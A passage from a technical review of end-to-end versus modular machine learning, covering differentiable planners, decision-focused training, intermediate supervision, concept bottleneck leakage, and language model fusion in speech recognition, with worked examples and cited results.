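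### Planners inside networks

Value iteration is a standard planning method that assigns each position s a value, the total reward obtainable from there. *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (2017) writes the repeated update as

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a, T is the probability of ending up in position s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Tamar and colleagues observed in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) that on a grid the sum is a convolution (the weighted sum over neighbouring cells used in image networks) and the maximum is another standard layer. Repeating the two layers K times performs K rounds of planning. Gradients can pass through these layers because the value of the best action changes continuously, even when the best action switches abruptly.

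*Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits the network with avoiding separately trained models of rewards and movements, whose errors would propagate into the plan. But the built-in structure is restrictive. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that the convolution makes the movement probabilities the same everywhere on the grid. Since a wall changes where a move leads, the network has to represent it another way, such as by a penalty in the learned "reward image" that the planner takes as input.

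Model-predictive control (MPC) plans a short series of actions using a model of how a machine moves, carries out the first, and then plans again. In *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, Amos and colleagues (2018) used KKT conditions to train such a controller to imitate an expert on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The controller learned the cost of each action and the model of motion, and they report that it needed significantly less data than a generic network. In a setting where it could not reproduce the expert exactly, it also did better than the traditional approach of fitting the model to observed motion.

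Later work has applied the method to flying and driving. *Imperative MPC* (2025) uses it to control a drone's orientation. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) treats the vehicle's dynamics and control limits as known, and uses a network only to supply the planner's targets and costs, which are harder to specify by hand. Without the constraints, this design could match the flexibility of an ordinary network. It still takes more computation than an ordinary layer, even with a new solver that handles large batches on a graphics processor.

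### When training on the decision helps

Mandi and colleagues compared 11 techniques, including ordinary training on prediction error, across seven problems. In one problem, a linear model predicted the costs of 40 road segments from five features, and a solver found the cheapest route. They used 1,000 training examples and varied how far the true costs departed from a straight line, from degree 1 (no departure) to degree 8. They kept the model simple so that its predictions would be imperfect.

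At degree 1, ordinary training gave the lowest excess cost, SPO+ was slightly worse, and the other decision-focused methods were considerably worse. At degree 2, ordinary training and SPO+ tied for the lowest excess cost. Noise-based methods did best at degrees 4, 6 and 8. At degree 8, all but one of the decision-focused methods beat ordinary training.

The same noise-based methods did worse than ordinary training on a portfolio problem with a quadratic limit on risk. Mandi and colleagues suspect that these methods are unsuited to such constraints. SPO+ did slightly better than ordinary training on this problem, except at degree 1. An engineer who chose a method because it did well on routes could get a worse system than the original pipeline.

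A more flexible predictor can also reduce the benefit. Elmachtoub and Grigas's route experiments compared a linear model trained with SPO+ to a random forest, a more flexible model, trained only to predict costs. When the true costs were far from linear, the random forest performed much worse with 1,000 examples but about equally well with 5,000. Decision-focused training may also offer no advantage on very small datasets. Mandi and colleagues cite a study of delivery routes with fewer than 200 examples that found no advantage and attributed this to the lack of data.

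### Computation and biased gradients

Decision-focused training normally runs the solver for every example on every pass through the data. Amos and Kolter's solver handled a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables, in 0.18 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for Gurobi, a commercial solver that could not process the batch in parallel. Computing the gradients then added almost no time, because it reused the most expensive part of the calculation. But the solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, and in 2017 Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables.

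Engineers can save time by storing earlier solutions and running the solver on only about 5% of the examples. For problems with whole-number answers, they can allow fractions during training. In one study that Mandi and colleagues describe, allowing fractions made no significant difference to the final decisions.

Other shortcuts deliberately use a wrong gradient. One treats the solver, during backpropagation only, as if it just reversed the sign of its input. In the two-road example, each training step then raises the predictions for A and B in proportion to their true times of 10 and 12. The prediction for B rises faster, so the planner chooses A once both pass 14 minutes. Both predictions keep growing even after the decision is right. Rescaling the predicted costs to a fixed overall size, as the shortcut's inventors recommend, stops the growth but also discards the unit of minutes.

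*DT²* (2026) notes that having to differentiate through a solver can limit how complex the models and policies are. It instead trains a simulation to rank a given set of policies correctly, which places few restrictions on them.

### What the solver's inputs mean after training

A solver returns solutions that satisfy its constraints, whatever costs the network predicts. For example, a delivery plan never overloads a van if the planner has the van's true capacity. Mandi and colleagues stress that this guarantee requires the constraints to be known in advance. If a network predicts them, the solution may satisfy the predicted constraints but violate the real ones.

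Joint training can cause such an error. Suppose engineers train the speed controller to imitate drivers who go 35 in a 30 zone. The gradient with respect to the desired speed is zero, so the whole correction goes to the network that reads the sign. That network learns to output 35, and the controller still never exceeds the limit it receives.

A network can also hide a mistake in the engineered part. Suppose an engineer programs a braking controller for a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second, but the real car slows by only 5. At 20 metres per second, the controller calculates a stopping distance of 25 metres, but the car needs 40. Joint training can compensate by training the camera network to report five-eighths of every distance. If an engineer later enters the correct braking figure without retraining the network, the car will start braking 64 metres from an obstacle instead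 of 40. Even before that change, any other stage that uses the reported distances, perhaps to judge a gap in traffic, will have been receiving wrong values.

Elmachtoub and Grigas show the same kind of distortion in a small example, where straight lines predict the curved costs of two roads. The lines trained on the decision choose the right road for all 20 data points, yet they "do not remotely approximate" the costs. Many other pairs of lines would do equally well, as long as they cross in the right place. Amos and colleagues' controller provides similar evidence. Its motion model imitates the expert better than the model that best fits the observed motion, so the two models must differ.

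There is also evidence that inputs can keep their meaning. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ recovers the true average costs if the model is fully flexible, data are unlimited, one choice is best on average, and the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average. Travel times probably violate the symmetry condition, since long delays are more common than equally large savings. In one of the paper's examples with skewed costs, a model trained with SPO+ predicts zero for two costs that both average 2.

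*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) argues that linear models trained this way remain interpretable. They are interpretable in that an engineer can follow how each feature affects the decision, but the predicted costs may still be wrong.

Amos and Kolter tested whether an optimisation layer could learn to remove noise from signals made of flat steps. The standard method penalises differences between neighbouring points. Starting from random numbers, the layer learned a matrix that also mostly compared neighbouring points, so people could still interpret it. However, its test error was 53.3, against 16.5 for the standard method and 29.8 for an ordinary network. In this test, the engineered structure was most useful as a starting point. When the researchers started from the standard matrix and trained it further, the error fell to 14.4.

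Engineers can limit the distortion by fixing whatever they know accurately, such as a vehicle's dynamics, and learning only the rest. Elmachtoub and Grigas also suggest adding ordinary prediction error to the decision loss, which pulls the predicted costs towards the true ones. Their method already requires the true costs for training, so engineers can measure how far the predictions are from them. A learned reward image may have no correct values to compare it with.

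## Labels and losses for the intermediate stages

Elmachtoub and Grigas's suggestion of adding prediction error to the decision loss is one case of a more general compromise, called intermediate supervision. Engineers train the whole system jointly, but also penalise errors in its intermediate results. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

Each L_i is an auxiliary loss, which usually measures the error in one intermediate result, and the weight λ_i determines how much that error counts. Driving networks often have such losses for object detection, and some language models receive rewards for individual reasoning steps.

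If the weights on the intermediate losses are close to zero, training is ordinary end-to-end learning. With very large weights, a labelled stage learns almost entirely from its own labels, and the later stages learn to use its output, much as in a pipeline.

In between, the two losses can pull a parameter in opposite directions. In the two-stage example from the start (h = a·x and y = b·h, with x = 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5), the output was 3 instead of 5, and the slope of the final loss for a was −4, so a should rise. If an annotator has labelled the correct value of h as 5, but the first stage gives 6, the slope of the intermediate loss (h − 5)² for a is +4, so a should fall. With a weight of 1 on the intermediate loss, the two slopes cancel and only b changes at this step. With a weight of 0.1 a rises, and with a weight of 10 it falls.

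This conflict is temporary, because a = 2.5 and b = 1 satisfy both losses. It would be permanent if b were fixed at 0.5, since a correct output would then need h = 10. The best compromise would be h ≈ 8.6 with a weight of 0.1, 6 with a weight of 1, and 5.1 with a weight of 10. A suitable weight also depends on the units of h. Recording h in centimetres instead of metres makes its squared error 10,000 times larger. So engineers usually have to find a good weight by trial and error.

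### Hints for a shape task

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) designed a task that is easy for people. Each image contains three shapes, each made of five squares, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees and sometimes doubled in size. The system has to decide whether all three shapes are the same. Most of the general-purpose methods they tried, including decision trees and a convolutional network, were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing.

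They then built a network in two parts. The first part outputs 11 numbers for each of 64 patches of the image, and the second combines these into a yes or no. Trained only on the final answers for 80,000 images, the network had a test error of 12.4%, and a larger version had 6.7%. When the researchers also labelled the shape in each patch, the error was 0.01%. With 20,000 images, the test error was 48.6% without the shape labels and 30.7% with them. The network trained without shape labels made no errors on its 20,000 training images, so it had memorised them without learning the rule.

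The researchers trained the two parts of the network with hints separately, which makes it a pipeline. Its success is therefore evidence that the labels help, but not that combining the losses does. In a further experiment they combined the losses, starting with all the weight on the hints and lowering that weight to 0.1 over 10,000 updates. This network learned faster than one without hints, which overfitted. The labels may be necessary only at the start. After a single pass through 40,000 images with hints, the test error was still 39%, but further training on the final answers alone reduced it to zero.

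Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, showed that the task could be learned without hints. Using newer training techniques, they reached 1% error on the 80,000 images with a generic network that had 98.5% fewer parameters. Even the original network made progress when they trained it for more than 1,000 passes. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found guided training unnecessary on a version with two shapes if the network's internal features changed enough during training.

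Ramapuram and Webb also proposed a harder task, in which the network must decide whether eight symbols of up to four kinds form matching pairs. The standard networks they tested never exceeded 92% accuracy, even after 100 million examples. A new design that adds up evidence for each kind of symbol across the whole image reached 100% when trained only on final answers. So a suitable architecture, once someone has devised it, can sometimes replace intermediate labels.

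### A second loss from the same transcript

An auxiliary loss doesn't always need extra labels. A common kind of speech recogniser writes a transcript one character at a time, using a mechanism called attention to choose which parts of the recording to use for each character. The attention isn't required to follow the order of the speech. Kim, Hori and Watanabe (2016) observed in *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning* that it chose the wrong parts of noisy recordings and was slow to learn on long ones.

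They added a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which requires the network to assign a character or a blank to every short slice of sound. Merging repeats and then deleting blanks gives the transcript, so "c c – a t t" spells "cat". The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the sequences that spell the correct transcript, much like the cheque reader's forward penalty. The CTC loss and the original loss share an encoder, the part of the network that turns sound into features. Because every sequence that spells the correct transcript has the characters in the right order, the CTC loss pushes the encoder towards features that support a left-to-right alignment.

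Kim and colleagues gave the CTC loss a weight of λ and the attention loss a weight of 1 − λ. The table gives the percentage of wrong characters on test recordings:

| Training data | Attention only | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | CTC only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, 80 hours | 8.17 | 7.36 | 8.31 | 8.45 | 8.97 |
| Clean speech, 15 hours | 17.01 | 14.53 | 16.24 | 21.30 | 20.34 |
| Noisy speech, 18 hours | 47.58 | 44.99 | 46.49 | 48.34 | 48.79 |

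A weight of 0.2 reduced errors by 5.4% to 14.6% relative to attention alone. Larger weights sped up learning but lowered final accuracy, and with 15 hours of speech, a weight of 0.8 was worse than either method by itself. The best weight was the smallest one tried, so a smaller one might have done better. On one noisy recording, the combined system had learned the alignment by the fifth pass through the data, while attention alone had not learned it by the ninth.

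### Where the best weight lies

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, varied the weight all the way from separate to joint training. Their systems were ensembles, groups of networks that each attempt the whole task and then average their outputs. The loss was λ times the error of the averaged output plus 1 − λ times the average error of the individual networks. The table gives error rates on a task with 100 kinds of object, for three ensembles that use about the same amount of memory:

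| λ | 16 smaller networks | 8 medium networks | 4 larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 (joint) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

The medium and larger networks did best with separate training, while the smaller ones did best somewhere between separate and joint training. With 256 tiny networks on an easier task, nearly joint training was best, giving an error of 10.3% at λ = 0.95 against 16.3% for separate training. Webb and colleagues found that when large networks train jointly, one of them soon fits the data well enough to make the shared error small, and the others then learn little.

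Moving slightly away from fully joint training also made the ensemble of tiny networks more robust. At λ = 0.99 it was as accurate as with joint training, and it stayed that accurate when the researchers switched off more than half of the networks at random. These results transfer only loosely to pipelines, because networks in an ensemble work in parallel and one can do the whole job, while a recogniser in a chain cannot compensate for a segmenter that fails to find the characters.

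### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made a cleaner comparison for stages in a chain. In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage predicts concepts that people have chosen, and the second uses only those predictions to give the answer. One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the same two stages in three ways:

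- independently, with the second stage learning from the true concepts;
- in sequence, with the second stage learning from the trained first stage's predictions;
- jointly, with the answer loss plus λ times the concept losses.

They compared these with a standard network trained without concept labels, and with a "multitask" network that had to predict the concepts but could ignore them when giving the answer. X-ray errors are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3:

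| Training | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| In sequence | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Joint training did no better than sequential training on x-rays, but it was more than four percentage points more accurate on birds. Also on birds, training with concept labels but no bottleneck improved on the standard network, while forcing the answer through the concepts reduced accuracy.

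The bottleneck did help when the background was a misleading cue to the species. In another test, the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model.

A bottleneck is attractive mainly because a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the predicted concept values with the recorded ones. On x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its second stage had learned from true values. In a joint model with a concept weight of 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. The second stage had adapted to concept values that no longer matched the labels, so the true values differed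 from the inputs it was trained on.

### Hidden information in the concepts

A concept value can match its label and still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a network outputs 0.91 for "black wings" on one species and 0.97 on another. Both count as yes, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart. The usual concept loss, −log p, is 0.094 for the first value and 0.030 for the second. At a weight of 0.01, which Koh and colleagues used for birds, the lower value adds only about 0.0006 more to the total loss, so even a tiny improvement in the final answer can outweigh it.

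*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by training x-ray models with only one concept each. If a model's predicted concept value carried information only about the concept, the model should have done about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. That predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across the ten concepts. Joint models did much better, with errors from 0.44 to 0.50, so their single value must have carried more information about the grade than the concept did. Independently trained models had errors from 0.58 to 0.79. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that keeps the concepts usable as intended.

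When the stages are trained in sequence, the first never receives a gradient from the answer, but leakage can still occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage under it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a first stage to recognise handwritten 4s and 5s, using a dataset that contained neither. A second stage then had to decide from the two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were always "no", so they could support only 50% accuracy, yet the system reached 69%. The probabilities reflect how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which is a clue to which digit it is.

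Leakage was far stronger in a joint model with a missing concept. The task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of them. Knowing only two of the signs allows a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999 by encoding information about the third number in the other two concepts. Adding a spare, unlabelled value to hold the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the concepts still mixed.

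The most direct fix for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that such models, when their concepts are trained separately, cannot leak by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about the input. Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but 112 bits can still distinguish a vast number of pictures. Rounding also blocks the gradient, which rules out ordinary joint training.

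Another approach represents each concept with several numbers instead of one, to recover accuracy. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this tends to increase leakage and may make the model less interpretable.

Some researchers now doubt that all leakage should be removed. *Leakage and Interpretability* suggests that information shared between concepts may help a model correct errors. For example, if the value for "black wings" also contains information about the tail, the second stage can recover from a wrong tail prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the second stage to the concepts can substantially reduce accuracy. This defence is reasonable if engineers want accurate answers, but leakage would still mislead a doctor who reads the concepts as an explanation.

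### The price of intermediate labels

Concept labels cost money, but they can reduce the number of examples needed. On x-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. They also analysed a simple linear case with d inputs and k concepts. As the number of examples grows, the avoidable error of independently trained stages, relative to that of a standard model, is at most

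$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Here r is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by that of the noise in the answers. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. If the two variances are equal, the bound rises to about 0.5. Labels are therefore most valuable when a few concepts are easier to measure than the answer. They are also cheaper if a doctor who is already examining each x-ray can add the ratings.

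A stage trained on correct labels may still use the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues applied several methods for locating the parts of a picture that affect a prediction, and none traced "leg colour" to the bird's leg, even in independently trained models. The researchers acknowledge that these methods may be unreliable. The labels could also be responsible. Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the leg colour from that.

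The choice of concepts also limits accuracy. The ten x-ray concepts are unusually complete, since a predictor given all their true values had an error of only 0.16. For tasks with less complete concepts, engineers can add a direct connection from the input to the answer, which carries information the concepts miss. Koh and colleagues warn that this makes human correction less effective. If a radiologist tells the model that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, it may still affect the grade through the direct connection.

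## Speech recognition and its external language models

The statistical speech recognisers that Sutton praised were pipelines. Single networks trained to turn sound into text have since replaced most of them, but engineers soon began to add back one of the old parts, the external language model, which learns from text alone which word sequences are likely.

### The classical recogniser

A classical recogniser looks for the words y that are most probable given a recording x. By Bayes' rule,

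$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{p(x)}$$

The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words. The second is the probability of the words before anyone hears the recording. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. According to McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, this rule gave engineers a clear theoretical framework for building the model of sound and the model of language separately. The whole system has four parts:

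- The acoustic model scores how well each short slice of sound, often 10 milliseconds, fits each speech sound, or phoneme. Engineers train it on transcribed recordings.
- The pronunciation dictionary spells out each word in phonemes. Experts write much of it by hand.
- The language model gives the probability of a word sequence. It needs only text.
- The search finds the word sequence with the best combined score. It has no training of its own, but engineers tune a few settings, such as the weight on the language model.

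The acoustic model usually relies on a hidden Markov model (HMM), which represents each phoneme as a few states in a fixed order. At each slice the speaker either stays in the current state or moves to the next, so a slowly spoken vowel simply takes up more slices. Older systems used Gaussian mixtures, a kind of statistical distribution, to calculate how probable a slice was in each state. In a hybrid system, such as the one that Cohen, Franco and colleagues (1992), in *Hybrid Neural Network/Hidden Markov Model Continuous Speech Recognition*, described, a neural network does this. A network trained to classify slices gives the probability of a state given the sound, which is the wrong way round for Bayes' rule. The usual remedy is to divide by how common the state is:

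$$p(x_t \mid s) \propto \frac{P(s \mid x_t)}{P(s)}$$

The division removes the network's learned preference for common sounds, so that the language model alone decides what is common.

Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, describe what it takes to build a hybrid. Their data came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks with 960 hours of transcribed training speech. They first divided each recording evenly among the states in its transcript, fitted a Gaussian model to the result, used that model to improve the division, and repeated this many times. They then distinguished phonemes by their neighbours, grouped the resulting states into about 12,000 classes, and adapted the model to each speaker. The final division supplied the labels for training the network. The table gives the percentage of word errors on the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets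 as they replaced or added parts:

| System | Word errors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to speakers | 23.1% |
| Neural network instead of Gaussian mixtures | 10.0% |
| Network trained further on whole sentences | 8.8% |
| Neural language model instead of word counts | 5.5% |
| Second ranking by a larger language model | 5.0% |

Better language models reduced the error rate from 8.8% to 5.0% without any change to the acoustic model. Some hand-chosen settings mattered almost as much. The second system in the table had an error rate of 15.9% with about 9,000 classes of sound instead of 12,000, and 12.3% with 20,000.

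Joint training of some of these parts is nearly as old as the hybrid. In the early 1990s, Bengio, De Mori and colleagues combined three small networks with an HMM to find plosives, short sounds such as p, t and b, in *Neural Network - Gaussian Mixture Hybrid for Speech Recognition or Density Estimation*. The networks alone reached 53% accuracy and the HMM alone 69%. Together they reached 81% after separate training, and joint training of all the parameters then raised this to 86%. The joint objective was the probability the HMM assigned to the networks' outputs, not recognition accuracy. In theory, the networks could have raised that probability by making their outputs more predictable and less informative, much like the collapse LeCun and colleagues warned about. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that such training could make performance worse, and suggested that separate training had given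 the system a good enough start to avoid this.

### One network for the whole task

Graves and Jaitly (2014), in *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and Baidu, in *Deep Speech* (2014), trained networks to turn sound into text with CTC, a loss that sums over all possible alignments between the two, so they did not need a label for every slice of sound. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) introduced a network with three parts, trained jointly on transcripts. Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compare these parts to those of a classical system. The listener turns sound into features, like an acoustic model. The attender selects the features needed for the next piece of text. The speller predicts that piece from those features and the text so far, like a language model.

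According to Chiu and colleagues at Google, no network of this kind had yet beaten a state-of-the-art conventional recogniser on a large-vocabulary task. They trained theirs on about 12,500 hours of voice searches and, through a series of changes, reduced its word error rate from 9.2% to 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for Google's conventional system. On dictation, the network's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.0% for the conventional system.

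The largest relative gain came from a change of objective. The ordinary loss rewards a high probability for each correct piece of text, which is not quite the same as making few word errors. Further training to minimise the expected number of word errors among the network's best candidates cut its error rate from 6.7% to 5.8%. Before this step, it had only matched the conventional system. Joint training therefore doesn't rule out objective mismatch, since engineers can train a whole network on a loss that differs from what they care about.

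Both systems still used an external 80-gigabyte language model to re-rank their best candidates, which lowered the network's error rate from 5.8% to 5.6%. Excluding that model, the network took up 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 7.2 for the conventional system.

### How much the amount of speech matters

Lüscher and colleagues compared a hybrid with an attention-based network on all of LibriSpeech and on a 100-hour part of it. The table gives word errors on the two test sets:

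| Training speech | System | External language model | Clean speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | hybrid | word counts | 5.8% | 18.6% |
| 100 hours | attention | none | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| 960 hours | hybrid | word counts | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 960 hours | attention | none | 4.8% | 15.4% |

The hybrid system made fewer errors with both amounts of data, but the gap narrowed as the data increased. On clean speech, the attention system made about two and a half times as many errors as the hybrid with 100 hours of data, and only 9% more with 960 hours.

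The comparison favoured the hybrid because only it had an external language model. LibriSpeech comes with about 800 million words of text for building one, while the transcripts of all 960 hours of speech contain about 10 million. A network trained on 100 hours would have had roughly a million words to learn from. However, the hybrid stayed ahead when both systems had strong neural language models and all 960 hours of speech. Its error rate was 2.3% on clean speech and 5.0% on harder speech. The attention system's rates were 2.8% and 9.3% according to the paper's results table, but 3.2% and 9.9% according to its text.

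Another group's attention system, trained with artificially altered copies of the recordings, had already reached 2.5% and 5.8%. This suggests that much of the hybrid's lead came from needing less varied training data. At Google, with about 13 times as much speech as LibriSpeech, the single network did better. The two studies are consistent with the view that joint training works better once there is enough data, but they can't show how much is enough because they used different speech and designs.

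By 2026, hybrids had largely disappeared from public comparisons. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, since updated) compares 86 systems as of 27 March 2026, and none of the 74 open-source designs it lists relies on an HMM to produce the text. These open systems use CTC, attention-based decoders, large language models, or transducers, which resemble CTC except that each output also depends on the text so far. Commercial suppliers mostly don't disclose their designs. Some researchers still use hybrids, and *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) includes one alongside attention, CTC and transducer models.

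### Why a separate language model returned

A network trained end to end to turn speech into text learns only from recordings paired with transcripts. McDermott and colleagues note that, no matter how much paired speech is available, there is typically orders of magnitude more text without audio.

Vocabulary also changes faster than pronunciation. When a new medicine goes on sale, or a company that sells dictation software to law firms starts selling it to hospitals too, the recogniser has to handle unfamiliar words in familiar accents. In a classical recogniser, engineers can retrain the language model on new text and add entries to the dictionary. A single network has no separate language model to retrain, and most methods of adapting one need new recordings. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*,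 state that such networks are more vulnerable than hybrids to a change of domain (the kind of speech and subject matter).

### Shallow, deep and cold fusion

The simplest way to add a language model is shallow fusion. Engineers train it separately and combine its score with the recogniser's:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p_{\text{external}}(y)$$

The recogniser produces a transcript piece by piece. At each step, a search keeps several partial transcripts, those with the best combined scores. Engineers choose the weight λ by trying different values on held-out recordings.

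Deep fusion also starts with two separately trained models, but combines their internal states. A gate, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the language model's state, controls how much of that state reaches the output layer. Engineers then train only the gate and the output layer.

*Cold Fusion* (Sriram, Jun and colleagues, 2017) attaches a finished language model before training the recogniser and keeps it fixed while the recogniser learns. A gate that depends partly on the recogniser's state means the system can rely more on the language model when the speech is unclear. The connection uses the language model's predictions instead of its internal activity, so engineers can replace the language model later.

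Sriram and colleagues trained a recogniser on about 650 hours of people reading search queries and tested it on people reading film transcripts. Its word error rate was 43.5% without an external language model, 37.5% with deep fusion and 27.5% with cold fusion. A recogniser trained on recordings of film transcripts had an error rate of 17.6%. The language model was trained on both kinds of text, so cold fusion closed more than half of the gap between the two recognisers without any recordings from the new domain.

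Cold fusion also changed what the recogniser learned. Without a language model, shrinking the decoder, the part that produces the text, from 960 units to 64 raised the error rate on search queries from 14.7% to 34.0%. With cold fusion, the error rate rose only from 11.5% to 17.4%, presumably because the decoder could rely on the language model for most of the knowledge of language.

Sriram and colleagues did not test shallow fusion, however. Toshniwal, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition*, compared all three methods on telephone conversations and on Google's voice searches and dictation. The table gives word errors:

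| Method | Telephone | Voice search | Dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external model | 22.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Shallow fusion | 21.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Deep fusion | 21.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Cold fusion | 21.8% | 5.3% | 3.9% |

Shallow fusion, which trains nothing jointly, was best or tied for best on all three tests. But cold fusion produced better lists of candidates. When a large language model reranked the top eight, cold fusion's error rate on voice searches fell to 5.0%, while shallow fusion's stayed at 5.3%. The domain changed much less in these tests than in the one with film transcripts, so they may understate cold fusion's advantage on unfamiliar speech. However, cold fusion takes a lot of work to maintain if either model changes often, because the recogniser has to be trained with the language model attached.

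### Subtracting the internal language model

A recogniser trained on transcripts learns how words sound and also which words are likely, and researchers call the latter knowledge its internal language model. Shallow fusion adds an external language model without removing the internal one. Sriram and colleagues give the example of a network trained on legal text, which would still tend towards legal phrasing after engineers had added a medical language model.

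Bayes' rule shows how to remove them. Suppose that two domains differ in which sentences people say, but that any given sentence sounds the same in both. Writing out the rule for each domain and dividing gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The language model for the old domain is the internal one, and the model for the new domain is the external one. Taking logarithms and giving each model a tunable weight leads to the corrected score:

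$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda_1 \log p_{\text{internal}}(y) + \lambda_2 \log p_{\text{external}}(y)$$

McDermott and colleagues point out that this applies to whole sentences the same kind of correction the hybrid made for single slices of audio when it divided by how common each state was.

Suppose a recogniser trained in law courts is moved to a hospital, where a nurse says "check the port", meaning a device implanted under the skin. The recogniser hesitates between "tort" and "port":

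| | "tort" | "port" |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, given the sound | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Internal language model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| External (medical) language model | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The recogniser prefers "tort" by four to one, although the sound itself favours "port". Dividing the first row by the second gives 0.89 for "tort" and 2 for "port". With shallow fusion and a weight of 0.5, the scores are

- "tort": log 0.8 + 0.5 log 0.1 = −1.37
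- "port": log 0.2 + 0.5 log 0.9 = −1.66

so the system still writes "tort". Subtracting the internal model, also with a weight of 0.5, adds 0.05 to the score for "tort" and 1.15 to the score for "port". The new scores are −1.32 and −0.51, and the system writes "port".

Raising the external model's weight to 1 would also have corrected this word, but a high weight lets the language model override clear speech elsewhere. In McDermott and colleagues' tuning experiments, errors with shallow fusion rose again once the weight passed about 0.35. With subtraction, the best weight on the external model was 0.5 or more, so the system could make more use of the new text.

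The density ratio method was tested on voice searches, using a recogniser trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube videos and an external language model trained on 21 million voice-search transcripts. To estimate the recogniser's internal language model, the method trains another language model on the YouTube transcripts and subtracts its score. The word error rate was 17.5% for the recogniser alone, 14.5% with shallow fusion, which adds the external model without this subtraction, and 12.5% with the density ratio.

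Meng and colleagues instead estimated the internal model from the recogniser itself. They set the input from the sound to zero inside the network and recorded which pieces of text it still predicted. This needs no extra training and no third model. They tested it on two recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft's services:

| Test speech | Recogniser | No external model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio | Internal estimate |
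|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | transducer | 8.97% | 7.53% | 6.74% | 6.36% |
| Audiobooks | attention | 8.61% | 5.33% | 5.09% | 4.87% |
| Dictation | transducer | 16.16% | 15.77% | 15.64% | 14.70% |
| Dictation | attention | 14.08% | 12.96% | 12.89% | 12.36% |
| Meetings | transducer | 20.64% | 20.47% | 20.60% | 19.97% |
| Meetings | attention | 19.46% | 18.87% | 18.85% | 18.25% |

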